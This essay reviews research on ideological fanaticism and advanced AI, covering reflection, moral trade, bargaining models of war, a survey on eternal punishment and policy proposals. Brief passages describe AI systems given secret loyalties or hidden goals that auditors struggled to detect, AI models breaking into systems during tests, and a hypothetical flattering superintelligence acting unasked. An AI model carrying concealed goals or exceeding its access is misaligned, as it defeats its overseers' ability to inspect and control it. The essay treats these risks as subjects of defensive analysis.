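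A long reflection would pursue the same goal through public debate. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest that each participant could run billions of simulations of themselves that think for millions of years from different starting points. Better information alone might settle many disputes. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences. MacAskill and Moorhouse were surprised by how many readers of their drafts thought that even a global dictator would probably work out what was good and do it.

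Moral trade could deal with the disagreements that remained. In a moral trade, people with different values strike a bargain that each side considers an improvement by its own values. If Annie cares most about recycling and Bob cares most about litter, Bob can agree to recycle if Annie stops littering. On a larger scale, people who wanted a pleasant and familiar life could have the Milky Way, while a small group who wanted as much happiness as possible could have all the other galaxies. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted without agreeing on values. AI could find such deals and enforce the contracts.

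On this view, fanatics who learn the facts will probably abandon their fanaticism, and any who remain fanatical will accept a share of the universe and leave everyone else in peace.

### Why reflection might drive people apart

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that reflection would bring most people to the same values. They compare reflection to a walk. Two people who start from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, whatever directions they choose, but they could be very far apart after a hundred miles. People today agree on the value of health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, they will have to decide what to use them for.

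Such disagreements matter a great deal if eutopia, a future close to the best possible, is hard to reach, as Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* argues. Even two people who concluded that only happiness mattered might disagree about which experiences were best and what kinds of minds should have them, and each might think the other's ideal future wasted most of its potential. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes another dispute between people who are not fanatics, over whether a great future must be recognisably human or radically different from humanity today.

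Joe Carlsmith raised a similar doubt about people in general, not only people like Stalin, in "An even deeper atheism", which *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* quotes. He asked how much people's values differ and whether they would converge even "on reflection".

However, making fanatics harmless requires much less than agreement about the best possible future. A former persecutor could give up persecution while still disagreeing with everyone about God, art and family life. Doubts that people would agree on the best possible future are therefore not enough to show that fanaticism would survive reflection. There would also have to be some reason to think that fanatics in particular would still want to harm people.

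### Vindication and zeal

Althaus and co-authors argue that fanatics' deepest desire is often to see their beliefs vindicated, and that they try to change the world when it does not fit those beliefs. Yigal Amir, who assassinated the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995, apparently did so partly to make predictions in the Torah come true. Someone like Amir might use a superintelligent AI to fulfil prophecies without asking it whether they were true.

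Asking what people would want if they were "the people they wished they were," in Yudkowsky's phrase, is especially risky when those people are fanatics. Many people wish they were wiser or kinder, but a fanatic may wish he were more devout and less troubled by pity, and an AI that extrapolated this wish would make him worse. Althaus and co-authors also doubt that only humble terrorists could end up with an obedient superintelligence, since others could steal the technology.

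Holden Karnofsky was discussing this kind of idealization when he made his remark about people who would build an AI to promote their religion. He thought an AI that does what its user would have asked for if the user had known everything the AI knew "still has all the problems". He also quoted the researcher Carl Shulman's question of whether AI will make us "wiser or more powerfully insane".

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect many ordinary people to set limits on their reflection too. Politicians, for instance, choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice rather than whether it is mistaken. Even someone willing to listen might not follow the argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine trying to explain the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

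Still, some fanatics change their minds. Aimen Dean swore allegiance to Osama bin Laden as a young man and later spied on al-Qaeda for Britain. By his own account, he began to doubt after the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa, which killed more than 200 people, most of them Africans. He asked what justified killing so many bystanders, and a senior member referred him to a medieval ruling. Dean looked it up and found that it was about attackers who used captured Muslims as human shields while besieging a city. He remained a Muslim, and his own tradition gave him the means to recognise the mistake in al-Qaeda's argument.

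Religious groups can also abandon a central practice without abandoning their faith. The Mormon Church had endorsed polygamy for decades when its president, Wilford Woodruff, announced in 1890 that God had told him to end it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. But MacAskill and Moorhouse cite this as an example of outside pressure, because the American government had been trying to end polygamy. A ruler whose AI had made him secure would face no such pressure, and unlike Dean, he would not need to look up a ruling that suited him.

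### A ruler who does not want to change his mind

Althaus and co-authors imagine a theocratic leader who gains access to superintelligent AI in 2040, after a lifetime of ordering torture and executions. A simplified version of this ruler has three attitudes:

- He believes that God dictated a scripture which orders the execution of anyone who leaves the faith.
- He wants such people to die because he believes that God commands it.
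- He wishes never to revise this belief or this value, whatever the evidence.

If his AI then finds conclusive proof that a court official forged the passage about execution, its next step depends on how its designers defined his "real" preferences.

| Procedure | What the AI does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Follow his present wishes | Obeys his orders | The executions continue |
| Add knowledge and ignore his wish never to change | Asks what he would want if he understood the proof | He would lose the belief and the value that depends on it, so the executions stop |
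| Add knowledge but honour his wish never to change | Leaves his belief and value alone, and perhaps hides the proof | The executions continue |
| Make him more like the person he wishes he were | Asks what a more devout version of him would want | The executions continue and may spread to people who merely have doubts |

The facts and the ruler are the same in every row. Only the second procedure saves anyone, and it works only if the ruler's value still depends on his belief. After decades of persecuting these people, he may have come to hate them regardless of that belief. He would then go on hating them even after the proof took away his justification.

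Whether a fanatic's wish never to change would itself survive reflection can depend on where the AI starts, and nothing in his psychology determines where it should start. Suppose he wishes this because he thinks God forbids doubt, and he thinks so because the scripture says it. His wish then depends on his trust in the scripture, but it also protects that trust from evidence. He may lose both if the AI examines the scripture first, but he will keep both if it honours the wish first.

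More generally, MacAskill and Moorhouse say that idealizing procedures have "free parameters" that somebody has to choose. These include how much weight to give a person's first intuitions, which arguments count as persuasive, and how far the process may take people from their present views.

Choosing these settings is a moral decision, since in this example it determines who lives. Ignoring the ruler's wish overrides one of the things he cares about most. Althaus and co-authors point out that an AI acting in his interests might try to keep him from learning that his life's work had been a series of pointless atrocities. But honouring his wish means that other people die so that he can keep his peace of mind.

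Designers could not avoid the problem by telling the AI to ignore every wish of this kind, because most people would respect some of them. A recovering alcoholic may ask his friends to ignore any later request for a drink, and a mother may not want even the cleverest argument to persuade her to sell her child. To treat the ruler differently, the designers would have to judge his wish worse than the alcoholic's or the mother's, but idealization was supposed to make such judgements about the content of people's values unnecessary.

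Althaus and co-authors suggest that some fanatics might agree to a neutral learning process if it were presented as a way to confirm their faith. A believer who is sure he is right should expect more knowledge to vindicate him. This appeal might work on someone who is confident about the facts, but not on someone who regards testing God's word as a sin. A fanatic could also explain away proof that he was wrong, as Charles Freeman did when his daughter failed to rise on the third day.

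Another option is to give the AI fixed principles, so that it would let the ruler believe what he liked but refuse to execute anyone. Such an AI would no longer serve even his idealized wishes. It would also be dangerous if the people choosing its principles chose badly, for example by adopting the ruler's scripture.

### What surveys show about changing one's mind

Althaus and co-authors cite surveys suggesting that many people who are not fanatics also care less about the truth than people who trust reflection tend to assume.

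| Finding | Place | Source that they cite |
|---|---|---|
| 19% leaned against the view that beliefs should change with evidence | Western societies | Pennycook and colleagues (2020) |
| 30% would keep their religious beliefs if science conflicted with them | United States | World Values Survey |
| More than 50% agreed that religion is always right when it conflicts with science, and that theirs is the only acceptable religion | Iran | World Values Survey, 2017–2022 |
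| More than 90% agreed with the same two statements | Pakistan | World Values Survey, 2017–2022 |

The psychologist Gordon Pennycook and his colleagues asked people how far they agreed with statements such as "People should always take into consideration evidence that goes against their beliefs". For 19% of respondents, the average answer fell below the midpoint of the scale. Althaus and co-authors summarise this as around 20% of people not thinking their beliefs should be based on evidence. That is too strong, because someone just below the midpoint has only slight reservations. The statements were also about what people should do, not what respondents actually do. Many people who praise open-mindedness ignore unwelcome evidence, and some who distrust the idea may still change their minds when they see a good reason.

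The answers about science and religion are hard to interpret for other reasons. A believer may think the two never really conflict, or may be expressing loyalty to the faith. Iranians may also be afraid to give any other answer, because their government punishes people for insulting Islam. Most importantly, none of these questions was about hatred or violence. Someone who trusts scripture over science may believe that scripture commands kindness to strangers, and so pose no danger to anyone.

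No survey can reveal what people would want after years of reflection with a superintelligent adviser. Althaus and co-authors accept that most people might then put truth first, although they think this could depend on the reflection procedure. They also mention an experiment that gives some hope. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about a fifth on average. The effect lasted at least two months and appeared even among strong believers. But the participants had agreed to discuss their views with an AI, and presumably few had built their lives around a conspiracy theory.

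### When values can share the same resources

Fanatics whose values never changed might still accept a bargain. How much both sides could gain from it depends partly on whether their values are resource-compatible, meaning that the same resources can almost fully satisfy both.

Suppose two groups each own half a galaxy, and one cares only about bliss and the other only about wisdom. If each keeps to its own half, each gets 50% of what it could get from the whole galaxy. But they could instead fill the whole galaxy with people who are both blissful and wise. If combining the two aims reduced each by a tenth, both groups would get 90%.

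MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe a case in which this is impossible. Annie and Bob both think that worship matters most, but they worship different gods, and nobody can wholly devote the same act of worship to both. Annie may therefore gain more from a deal with Claudia, who cares about the environment, than from one with Bob, whose values look more like her own. Still, Annie and Bob could divide the galaxy and live in peace.

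A Nazi could not accept such a division, because he wants there to be no Jews anywhere and thinks every Jewish community makes the world worse, however far away it is. Unlike Bob's values, the Nazi's values cover what other people do with their own share. The same rule can be harmless or dangerous depending on whom it applies to. In the early 1990s Dean belonged to a strict religious study group in Saudi Arabia that banned *The Smurfs*, a children's cartoon, as a Western plot. The ban did outsiders no harm as long as it applied only to members, but people who wanted to ban the cartoon everywhere would leave nowhere for others to watch it.

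Fanatics may also reject a deal that would give them more of what they want, because they regard any compromise over a sacred value as betrayal. In a 2007 study of Israeli settlers and Palestinians, Jeremy Ginges and colleagues found that offers of money or other material benefits made people with sacred values more hostile to a peace deal, but that they became less hostile if the other side made a painful symbolic concession, such as giving up one of its own sacred claims. Some people who reject material offers may therefore accept a bargain that shows respect for their values. Such bargains are less promising with a fanatic who thinks his enemies should not exist, since the concession he wants is their destruction.

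In a comment on *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus illustrates his point that selfish people are easier to bargain with. He imagines AI developers whose cheapest training methods cause suffering. Altruists could pay them to use slightly less efficient methods, and both sides would be better off. A developer who wanted the suffering for its own sake would demand much more money and might refuse altogether.

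Offering to pay people not to cause harm also gives them a reason to threaten it. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat them unless he gives her what she wants. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that if people carried out even a few such threats, the harm could outweigh much of the good in the future. MacAskill has also suggested that people might change their own preferences to bargain for more, for instance by learning to value suffering.

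MacAskill and Moorhouse think that even a small minority with good values could achieve a great deal through trade if it controlled some resources. But a fanatic who ruled everything would have no need to bargain with such a minority. Moral trade is therefore more promising in a world divided among several powers, where fanatics would have to deal with people they could not overrule.

### Who should take part in a long reflection

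Althaus and co-authors doubt that humanity would ever hold a literal long reflection. But they think newer proposals, such as MacAskill's "viatopia", keep its emphasis on careful thought before irreversible decisions, and all such proposals have to settle who takes part. The obvious answer is to give every living person an equal say. This seems fair, and a wide range of views makes it more likely that somebody will notice a mistake. A small, uniform group might miss moral truths, if there are any to discover. If there are none, people have more reason to accept an outcome they helped to choose.

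These arguments work less well for fanatics, who join a discussion to win it. They would try to end the reflection early, lock in their own values and silence dissent, so including them could defeat the purpose of reflecting.

The way participants share power also matters. In 2018 MacAskill suggested dividing the universe equally among everyone alive and letting people trade afterwards, although he now seems less optimistic about such schemes. If 6–12% of humanity are fanatics, as Althaus and co-authors estimate, an equal division would give them 6–12% of the universe to rule as they liked. Making decisions jointly would prevent this, but fanatics could still have great influence as a minority. If two large blocs had 46% and 44% of the votes, fanatics with the remaining 10% could demand concessions from both. If decisions required 95% support, they could veto anything.

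Excluding fanatics creates different problems. Someone would have to decide who counts as a fanatic, and in 1836 John C. Calhoun would have included the abolitionists. A group confident enough in its own judgement to exclude others permanently may also show some of the dogmatism it fears. The people it excluded would have little reason to accept the result and might fight to prevent it.

Requiring participants in the reflection to pass a test of open-mindedness would exclude many people who are not fanatics. If the test barred anyone who thought religion was always right when it conflicted with science, more than 90% of Pakistanis would fail. Most participants would then come from rich Western countries, and they might mistake their shared assumptions for the results of careful thought.

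Organisers could avoid some of these difficulties by restricting outcomes instead of who takes part. Althaus and co-authors note that a system can allow every view to be heard while limiting what anyone may do, and can rely on many small decisions over time instead of one final choice. They most want a universal ban on deliberately inflicting extreme suffering on any sentient being against its will. They would also prohibit acts that fanatics find abhorrent, such as gratuitously burning their holy books, unless there were very strong reasons to allow them.

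A ban on torture would settle one moral question before the reflection began, and somebody would have to enforce it on people who never agreed to it. But it would rule out far fewer views than a test of who may speak. The theocratic ruler could keep his faith, refuse to read the proof of the forgery and try to convert everyone else. The organisers would need a second rule, against killing, to save the people he wants to execute, and he would probably call both rules an attack on his religion.

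## What fanatics with advanced AI might do

Fanatics who controlled advanced AI but not the whole world might go to war with their neighbours. If they were secure, they might use their power to punish people they hated or forbid ways of life they thought wicked. Political scientists have studied war much more closely than the other dangers and have a simple model of when it breaks out.

### Why some disputes end in war

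Wars are hard to explain because they waste lives and money, so both sides would usually have done better to agree on the outcome beforehand. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) showed that under very broad conditions there is a settlement that two rational states would both prefer to fighting.

In the model, states A and B dispute a prize worth 1. A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost A an amount a and B an amount b. Fighting is therefore worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. Both sides prefer a settlement to war if A's share x satisfies

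p − a ≤ x ≤ p + b

If the odds are even and war destroys 0.1 of value for each side, fighting is worth 0.4 to each, so any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both sides than fighting. The width of this range equals the total value destroyed, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

Now suppose A is sure that God is on its side and puts its chance of winning at 0.75. A expects fighting to be worth 0.65, so it demands at least that much. B still thinks the odds are even and will concede no more than 0.6, so they can't make a deal. In general, bargaining fails when A's estimate of its own chances exceeds B's estimate of them by more than the total cost of war. Here the difference is 0.25 and the total cost is 0.2. If war cost each side 0.3, the same overconfidence would not prevent a deal, because A would settle for 0.45 and B would concede up to 0.8.

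This is reassuring about nuclear war only if the fanatic minds the costs. Someone who thinks dying in battle is the highest honour may not. If A judged the odds correctly but valued the fighting itself at 0.15, its cost a would be −0.15 and it would again demand 0.65. The Islamic State may have been both overconfident and eager to fight. In 2014 it had a budget of perhaps $2 billion and took on a coalition backed by the United States, which spent hundreds of billions on its armed forces. Tens of thousands of volunteers from more than eighty countries still travelled to join it. Accurate forecasts from an AI might correct a fanatic's overconfidence, if he believed them, but they would not make him less eager to fight.

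Ordinary people usually have more reason than their leaders to avoid a war, because they suffer most of the deaths. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that this restraint disappears when the population shares its leaders' zeal.

### Threats, promises and bluffs

A settlement can also fail because one side doesn't trust the other to keep it. If A and B split the prize evenly, B gets 0.5. But if B thinks A will later seize B's half with probability q, the settlement is worth only 0.5 × (1 − q) to B. Once q exceeds 20%, this is less than the 0.4 B could expect from fighting now. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some small islands near Leningrad, partly because its leaders feared he would use them to demand more, and the Soviet Union invaded.

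Althaus and co-authors argue that fanatics are especially likely to have this problem, because people believe their threats more readily than their promises. Someone who knows that a fanatic considers him evil has good reason to take a death threat seriously but little reason to trust an offer of friendship. In Fearon's model, a believable threat does not cause a war by itself, since the other side may concede more. The threat becomes dangerous when the other side thinks conceding won't make it safe. Any expanding power can have this problem, though, whatever its ideology.

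Althaus and co-authors list five common causes of war and think fanaticism worsens four of them: overconfidence, refusal to compromise over sacred values, leaders who do not suffer war's harms, and promises that nobody trusts. The fifth is private information. States hide their strength and bluff about how hard they will fight, so their rivals may misjudge them. Fanatics do not obviously hide or bluff more than others, although they may take more risks when unsure. They may also be unusually open about their aims. Hitler, for example, published many of his, though many foreign politicians did not believe he meant them.

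Fanaticism could also make war more likely by destroying democracies. There is strong evidence that two democracies are much less likely to fight each other than other pairs of states are. But the evidence that democracies fight less overall is weak, so a fanatical takeover would mainly raise the risk of war with countries that are still democratic.

### Holy places and symbolic concessions

The model assumes that the two sides can divide the prize. The Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, the third holiest site in Islam, stands on the Temple Mount, the holiest site in Judaism. If both sides treat control of the place as a sacred value, neither will accept any split.

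Fearon doubted that indivisible goods explain many wars, because the two sides could take turns, draw lots, or compensate whoever went without. A coin toss would give each side the same chance as an evenly matched war, without any fighting. But a believer might feel that a politician who lost a shrine on a coin toss had betrayed his people, even if a soldier who lost it in battle had done his duty.

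People can react strongly to such trades, as Jeremy Ginges and colleagues found in their 2007 study. They questioned 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students. Participants considered hypothetical peace deals that required their side to give up something important, such as land in the settlers' case or the right of return in the refugees' case. Some saw only this basic deal, while others saw it with an added material benefit or a symbolic concession by the other side.

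Material benefits reduced opposition among people who did not treat the issue as sacred. Among those who did, material benefits increased anger and support for violence, while symbolic concessions reduced both. Nearly half of the settlers said that giving up the land could never be permissible, so this reaction was not limited to a small minority.

Fearon's model is wrong about these people because it assumes that adding money to a deal can never make it less attractive. It also leaves out a cheap way of making peace. However, the participants were reacting to hypothetical deals, and a leader who accepted a real one might be in danger from his own side. Islamist militants murdered the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat in 1981, two years after he signed a peace treaty with Israel, although the treaty has survived.

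Japan's surrender in 1945 offers some support for the finding about symbols. Its government kept fighting after the Allies had destroyed its navy and burned most of its large cities. When it offered to surrender, after two atomic bombs and a Soviet declaration of war, its main condition was that the emperor keep his position. The Americans did not formally agree, but they let him stay on the throne, a small concession for them that mattered enormously to the Japanese leaders.

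Advanced AI might prevent some wars by estimating each side's chances accurately and checking that both sides kept their promises, but it could not make two groups willing to share a shrine. If wars caused by ignorance and distrust became rarer, sacred values would cause a larger share of the rest. Althaus and co-authors add that wars in space could last extraordinarily long, and that warring superintelligences could cause far more suffering than any army has. These claims are speculative, but they show why people concerned about s-risks worry about war as well as deliberate cruelty.

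### A survey about eternal punishment

Retributivism is the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and that their suffering is good in itself. Most people are partly retributivist, but they usually want to punish only a fairly small number of serious wrongdoers, and for a limited time. A fanatic may want to punish far more people, and to punish them forever.

To find out how common such attitudes are, Althaus and co-authors surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. They analyzed only 1,084 (35%) of the responses. They excluded people who failed attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly, gave an impossible age, or gave percentages that added up to more than 110% when asked how many people deserve extremely happy lives and how many deserve endless pain.

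Survey participants rated three statements from 1 to 7, where 5 or more counted as agreement. To meet the survey's strictest standard for a statement, a participant had to agree with it, choose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and say that at least 1% of humanity deserves such pain forever.

| Statement (paraphrased) | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
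|---|---|---|
| If there were no hell, we should create one for all evil people | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system that causes deserving people unbearable pain for ever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

More than half of the participants thought that at least 1% of humanity (more than 80 million people) deserves unbearable pain for ever, and a quarter put the share at 7% or higher.

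Agreement with the statement about creating hell correlated at 0.25 with a measure of sadism and at 0.26 to 0.37 with several statements meant to measure fanaticism. The highest correlation was with the view that society should always follow the respondent's core principles, whether or not others agree. These correlations are modest, since even 0.37 accounts for only about 14% of the variation. People who tend to agree with any strongly worded statement would also produce some correlation, even if they weren't fanatics. The results fit the idea that fanaticism matters, but sadism predicts the attitude almost as well, so they do little to settle which is more dangerous.

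### How much to trust the answers

In the Pakistani sample, support for creating hell falls sharply when only consistent answers are counted. While 51% agreed that people should create hell if it did not exist, only 25% also chose "forever", and only 10.5% met all three conditions. In the American and British samples, 18–20% agreed with the statement, and well over half of those who agreed gave consistent answers to the other questions.

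Althaus and co-authors kept only 13% of the Pakistani participants, the lowest share in any country. If the Pakistani sample was the average size for the six countries, about 514 people, 67 would remain after the exclusions, and about 7 of those would meet all three conditions. The margin of error would be about 7 percentage points either way, even if those who remained were typical Pakistanis.

Random clicking cannot easily explain the higher figures, which are 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Someone clicking at random would have a 3 in 7 chance of agreeing with the statement about hell and a 1 in 11 chance of choosing "forever" from the list of durations, and would almost certainly pick at least 1%. The chance of doing all three is about 4%. But some careless respondents may have read "evil people", wanted to express disapproval, and chosen the most extreme answer each time. Estimates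 of American support for political violence fell considerably when other researchers screened out inattentive people and asked about specific acts.

Althaus and co-authors also analysed the 748 people who had passed additional checks, including one that their written answers showed real engagement. This group was somewhat less retributive, but the results were similar.

The comparison between countries is less reliable because the main British and American samples came from one online recruitment service and the samples from the other four countries came from another. The two services can recruit very different people. In the United States, 39% of participants from the first service were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% from the second, which is close to the national figure. Translation may also have made some statements sound milder or harsher, although professional translators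 did the work.

Even people who answered carefully may not have wanted to torture anyone. A Muslim or Christian who already believes in hell may have read the statement about creating one as a question about whether God's justice is good. Others may have wanted hell as a deterrent and hoped it would stay nearly empty.

People also say they want things in surveys that they would never act on. Althaus and co-authors reply that powerful AI could narrow this gap, because carrying out a wish might take no more effort than answering a question. The crew that bombed Hiroshima probably could not have brought themselves to kill its inhabitants by hand. The example is a good reason not to rely on squeamishness to prevent atrocities, but the crew acted under orders in a war and did not wish their victims endless pain. Nobody has tested whether people who want eternal punishment would still want it after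 hearing about a particular victim or thinking it over for a week.

### From an attitude to an s-risk

For such attitudes to cause suffering on an astronomical scale, several other things would have to go wrong.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Some people say they want others to suffer for ever | The survey, with the weaknesses described above |
| They would still want it when they could do it | Mostly conjecture, though many regimes have tortured people on a large scale |
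| One of them gains control of very powerful AI | Fanatics have ruled powerful states, but none has had such an AI |
| The AI can keep victims alive in pain or create digital minds that suffer | Conjecture, since nobody can do the first indefinitely or knows whether the second is possible |
| The AI obeys, and nobody stops it for a very long time | Conjecture |

Past regimes give only partial support to the second step. The Khmer Rouge held well over 10,000 people at Tuol Sleng, a prison in Phnom Penh, and tortured them until they confessed to imaginary plots. Althaus and co-authors think such places were crueler than they needed to be to extract confessions or frighten the public, so a desire for retribution was probably also a motive. But the guards killed nearly all the prisoners afterwards. No regime could have kept its victims alive forever, so we can't tell from history whether any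 would have wanted to.

If medicine could keep people alive indefinitely, fanatics could inflict more than 80 billion years of suffering by tormenting 1% of today's population for a thousand years. Digital minds could make the total far larger, because a computer might run many copies of the same victim.

The share of the public that holds an attitude is weak evidence of what the people in charge of an AI would do. Suppose ten people share control of it, and each has an independent 15% chance of wanting to create a hell. If any of them could do it alone, the chance that at least one would want to is about 80% (1 − 0.85¹⁰). If all ten had to agree, the chance would be less than one in a hundred million. The number of people who must consent therefore matters much more than whether the survey's true figure is 10% or 20%.

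The ten would not decide independently, however, if they were competing to prove their loyalty. Althaus and co-authors suggest that someone who proposed executing the enemy instead of tormenting him forever might then look like a traitor. The movement might even demand suffering from its own members as a form of purification. But such competition can also end a movement's rule. In 1794, Robespierre's colleagues in revolutionary France had him executed, largely because many feared they would be next.

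### Whether a believer would build a hell

The obvious religious objection to building a hell is that it would usurp God's role, since Christianity and Islam both teach that God created hell and alone decides who goes there. Althaus and co-authors accept this objection and say they know of no serious theologian who has proposed building one. Many believers also reject the idea of endless torment. Some Christians think God will eventually save everyone or that the damned cease to exist, and the Sufi tradition in Islam stresses God's mercy.

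A devout person who is sure that hell exists also has little reason to build one, since he can expect God to punish his enemies more severely than he could. The motive is stronger for someone who wants eternal punishment but doubts that God will provide it. This may partly explain why the Chinese participants, most of whom were atheists or agnostics, were among the most likely to endorse the idea. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* with a fantasy of keeping Hitler alive in endless agony, though he says he would never want to act on it. Secular fanatics could want the same for "traitors" or "counter-revolutionaries" without any religious teaching to stop them.

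However, religious people have sometimes tried to influence God's judgment. Althaus and co-authors cite a 2023 report by the news site IranWire, in which a former Iranian official said that prison staff had raped virgins before executing them, to keep them from going to paradise. The staff apparently believed in divine judgment and still tried to secure the verdict they wanted. Medieval Christians also burned heretics, even though they believed that only God could damn a soul.

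Other routes to a man-made hell are more speculative. Fanatics who try to fulfil prophecies might come to see building heaven and hell as an act of faith. Aquinas wrote that the saints in heaven see the sufferings of the damned and rejoice in God's justice. Althaus and co-authors imagine a flattering superintelligence that builds a believer the paradise he expects and, without anyone asking, adds a visible hell because his scriptures describe one.

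The theological objection therefore reduces the danger but does not remove it. Most believers would be horrified by the idea, and in a country whose rulers answered to them, they could probably prevent it. They would be less able to stop a single ruler who had his own interpretation of scripture and an AI that carried it out.

### Good futures that fanatics would forbid

Fanatics could also destroy most of the future's value without hurting anyone. Althaus and co-authors describe fanatics' preferences as "fussy", meaning that very few possible worlds satisfy them. Someone who demands obedience to hundreds of religious rules can accept far fewer societies than someone who treats human rights as sacred, who can accept almost any society that does not kill or torture people. If ten rules each independently excluded half of the ways people might live, only about one way in a thousand would remain.

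Most selfish people would presumably be satisfied with one galaxy, but a fanatic who objected to unbelief anywhere would have a reason to keep expanding. He might also ban digital minds as an abomination, even if enormous numbers of them could live extremely happy lives.

How bad this would be depends on disputed moral views. People who think we should create as many happy beings as possible would consider a ban on digital minds a catastrophe. Those who believe that nobody is wronged by never existing might see little harm in a modest religious civilisation whose members were content. A ban motivated by prejudice would rule out some of the best futures, but it could also prevent some of the worst, because digital minds that are never created can't be tortured.

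### Groups that want to bring about the end

A few fanatics want to destroy the world as it is because they believe something better will follow. In the bargaining model, no share of the prize can satisfy them, because they value the destruction itself. Threats of retaliation are also unlikely to deter people who expect to be rewarded after death.

Shoko Asahara, the leader of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, predicted an apocalyptic war that his followers would survive, and came to believe that the sect should help bring it about. The sect had thousands of members, plenty of money and several trained scientists. Its nerve gas attack in Tokyo killed 13 people and injured thousands. Its known biological attacks used botulinum toxin, which is not contagious, and anthrax, which hardly ever spreads between people. All of them failed, partly because the anthrax was a harmless strain used in vaccines.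 In 1992 members travelled to Zaire, apparently hoping to collect the Ebola virus, and seem to have returned without it. Althaus and co-authors say that the sect tried to start a global pandemic to "redeem" humanity, which probably overstates what it came close to doing.

Aum failed because it lacked skill, which AI could supply. Unlike a fanatic who wanted to rule forever, an apocalyptic group like this would not need a loyal army or a lead over other countries. It would only have to succeed once. Apocalyptic groups are therefore a threat even if fanatics never come close to governing, though they mainly threaten extinction rather than lasting suffering.

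## What each view would have people do

Althaus and co-authors admit that most of their proposals are not new. Someone who worried only about coups, or only about uncontrolled AI, would also support many of them. The table groups the main proposals by who has reason to support them.

| Measure | Who has reason to support it |
|---|---|
| Preventing AI-enabled coups | All five views |
| Securing model weights | All five views |
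| Protecting democratic institutions | All five views, though people worried about misaligned AI may rank it low |
| Testing AI systems for fanatical traits | Mainly the fanaticism view |
| Giving AI a humble and compassionate character | The fanaticism and malevolence views, and some people worried about misaligned AI |
| Forbidding deliberate extreme suffering | Mainly the fanaticism and malevolence views |
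| Limiting what fanatics may decide | The fanaticism view |
| Export controls and a lead for democracies | Disputed |
| Outside pressure on illiberal states | Disputed |

### Preventing AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar's 2025 report describes three ways in which AI could help a small group seize power. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. An engineer could give an AI system a secret loyalty that would remain after an army bought it. Or a few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them for planning and hacking. The report recommends that developers train their models to refuse to help with coups, let auditors search for secret loyalties, and give several institutions access to the best systems.

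Some developers have begun to do the first of these. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new version of its constitution, the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. It forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks. The reasoning is that past tyrants needed many people to cooperate, and that Claude should be able to refuse, as a soldier could.

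The obvious weakness is that the people best placed to carry out a coup may also be able to retrain the model. Outsiders would have to check that the model in use was the one trained on the published rules, and methods for doing this are immature. In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could talk to the model but not examine its weights or training data, failed. All four knew there was something to find, and a plotter would try much harder to hide a goal.

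A model also has to recognise a coup, which is hard when the plotters appear to follow the law. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that AI trained to follow the law might help, since coups are illegal by definition. But Hitler became chancellor lawfully, and in March 1933 the German parliament voted by 444 to 94 to let his government make laws without it. The police had kept the Communist deputies away and stormtroopers filled the building, so a brave judge could have called the vote invalid, but most judges accepted it. An AI would have to recognise what those judges did not act on, perhaps knowing only what the plotters chose to tell it.

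### Securing model weights

If a model's weights take up one terabyte, a thief can copy them over a connection of 10 gigabits per second in about 13 minutes. If the company limits outgoing traffic from the machines that store them to one megabyte per second, copying takes more than 11 days, which gives guards time to notice. Companies can also encrypt the weights and give fewer employees access to them.

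RAND, an American research organisation, has analysed these defences in detail. Althaus and co-authors cite its work to support their judgement that AI companies are not ready for attacks by the most capable states. Break-ins by AI models during tests in 2026 suggest that developers also have to protect their systems from one another.

Some developers publish their models' weights, so people can get them without stealing them. Security therefore mostly delays the spread of the best models, and the value of that delay depends on how defenders use it. Security also doesn't stop a fanatic who already runs the company. It may even help him, because fewer people can see what the most capable model is doing and raise the alarm. Letting outsiders inspect and use a model without being able to copy it would ease this conflict between security and oversight, though each new user gives attackers another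 possible way in.

### Protecting democratic institutions

Democracy's decline since the 2000s gives this work some urgency, but Althaus and co-authors concede that no political measure on their list scores exceptionally well on importance, tractability and neglectedness. They hope that even a slight improvement in how governments and charities spend the enormous sums already going to such work would be valuable.

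Those who concentrate on polarisation draw on the political scientist Lee Drutman, who argues that America's two-party system rewards each party for presenting the other as a mortal danger. Under proportional representation, parties usually need coalition partners after an election, so calling everyone else evil is a poor strategy. Drutman also favours fusion voting, in which several parties can nominate the same candidate, because it helps new parties form.

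Interwar Germany is an awkward example for this argument because it had proportional representation. Althaus and co-authors use it to show how two extremes feed each other, since the Communists and Nazis together rose from 13% of the vote in 1928 to 56% in 1933. In July 1932 the two parties won more than half of the seats, so no coalition of democratic parties could have held a majority. An American-style system might have been worse, because the Nazis were the largest party, with 37% of the vote, and could have won a majority alone. Electoral rules can slow extremists down, but they may not keep extremists out of power once half the voters support them.

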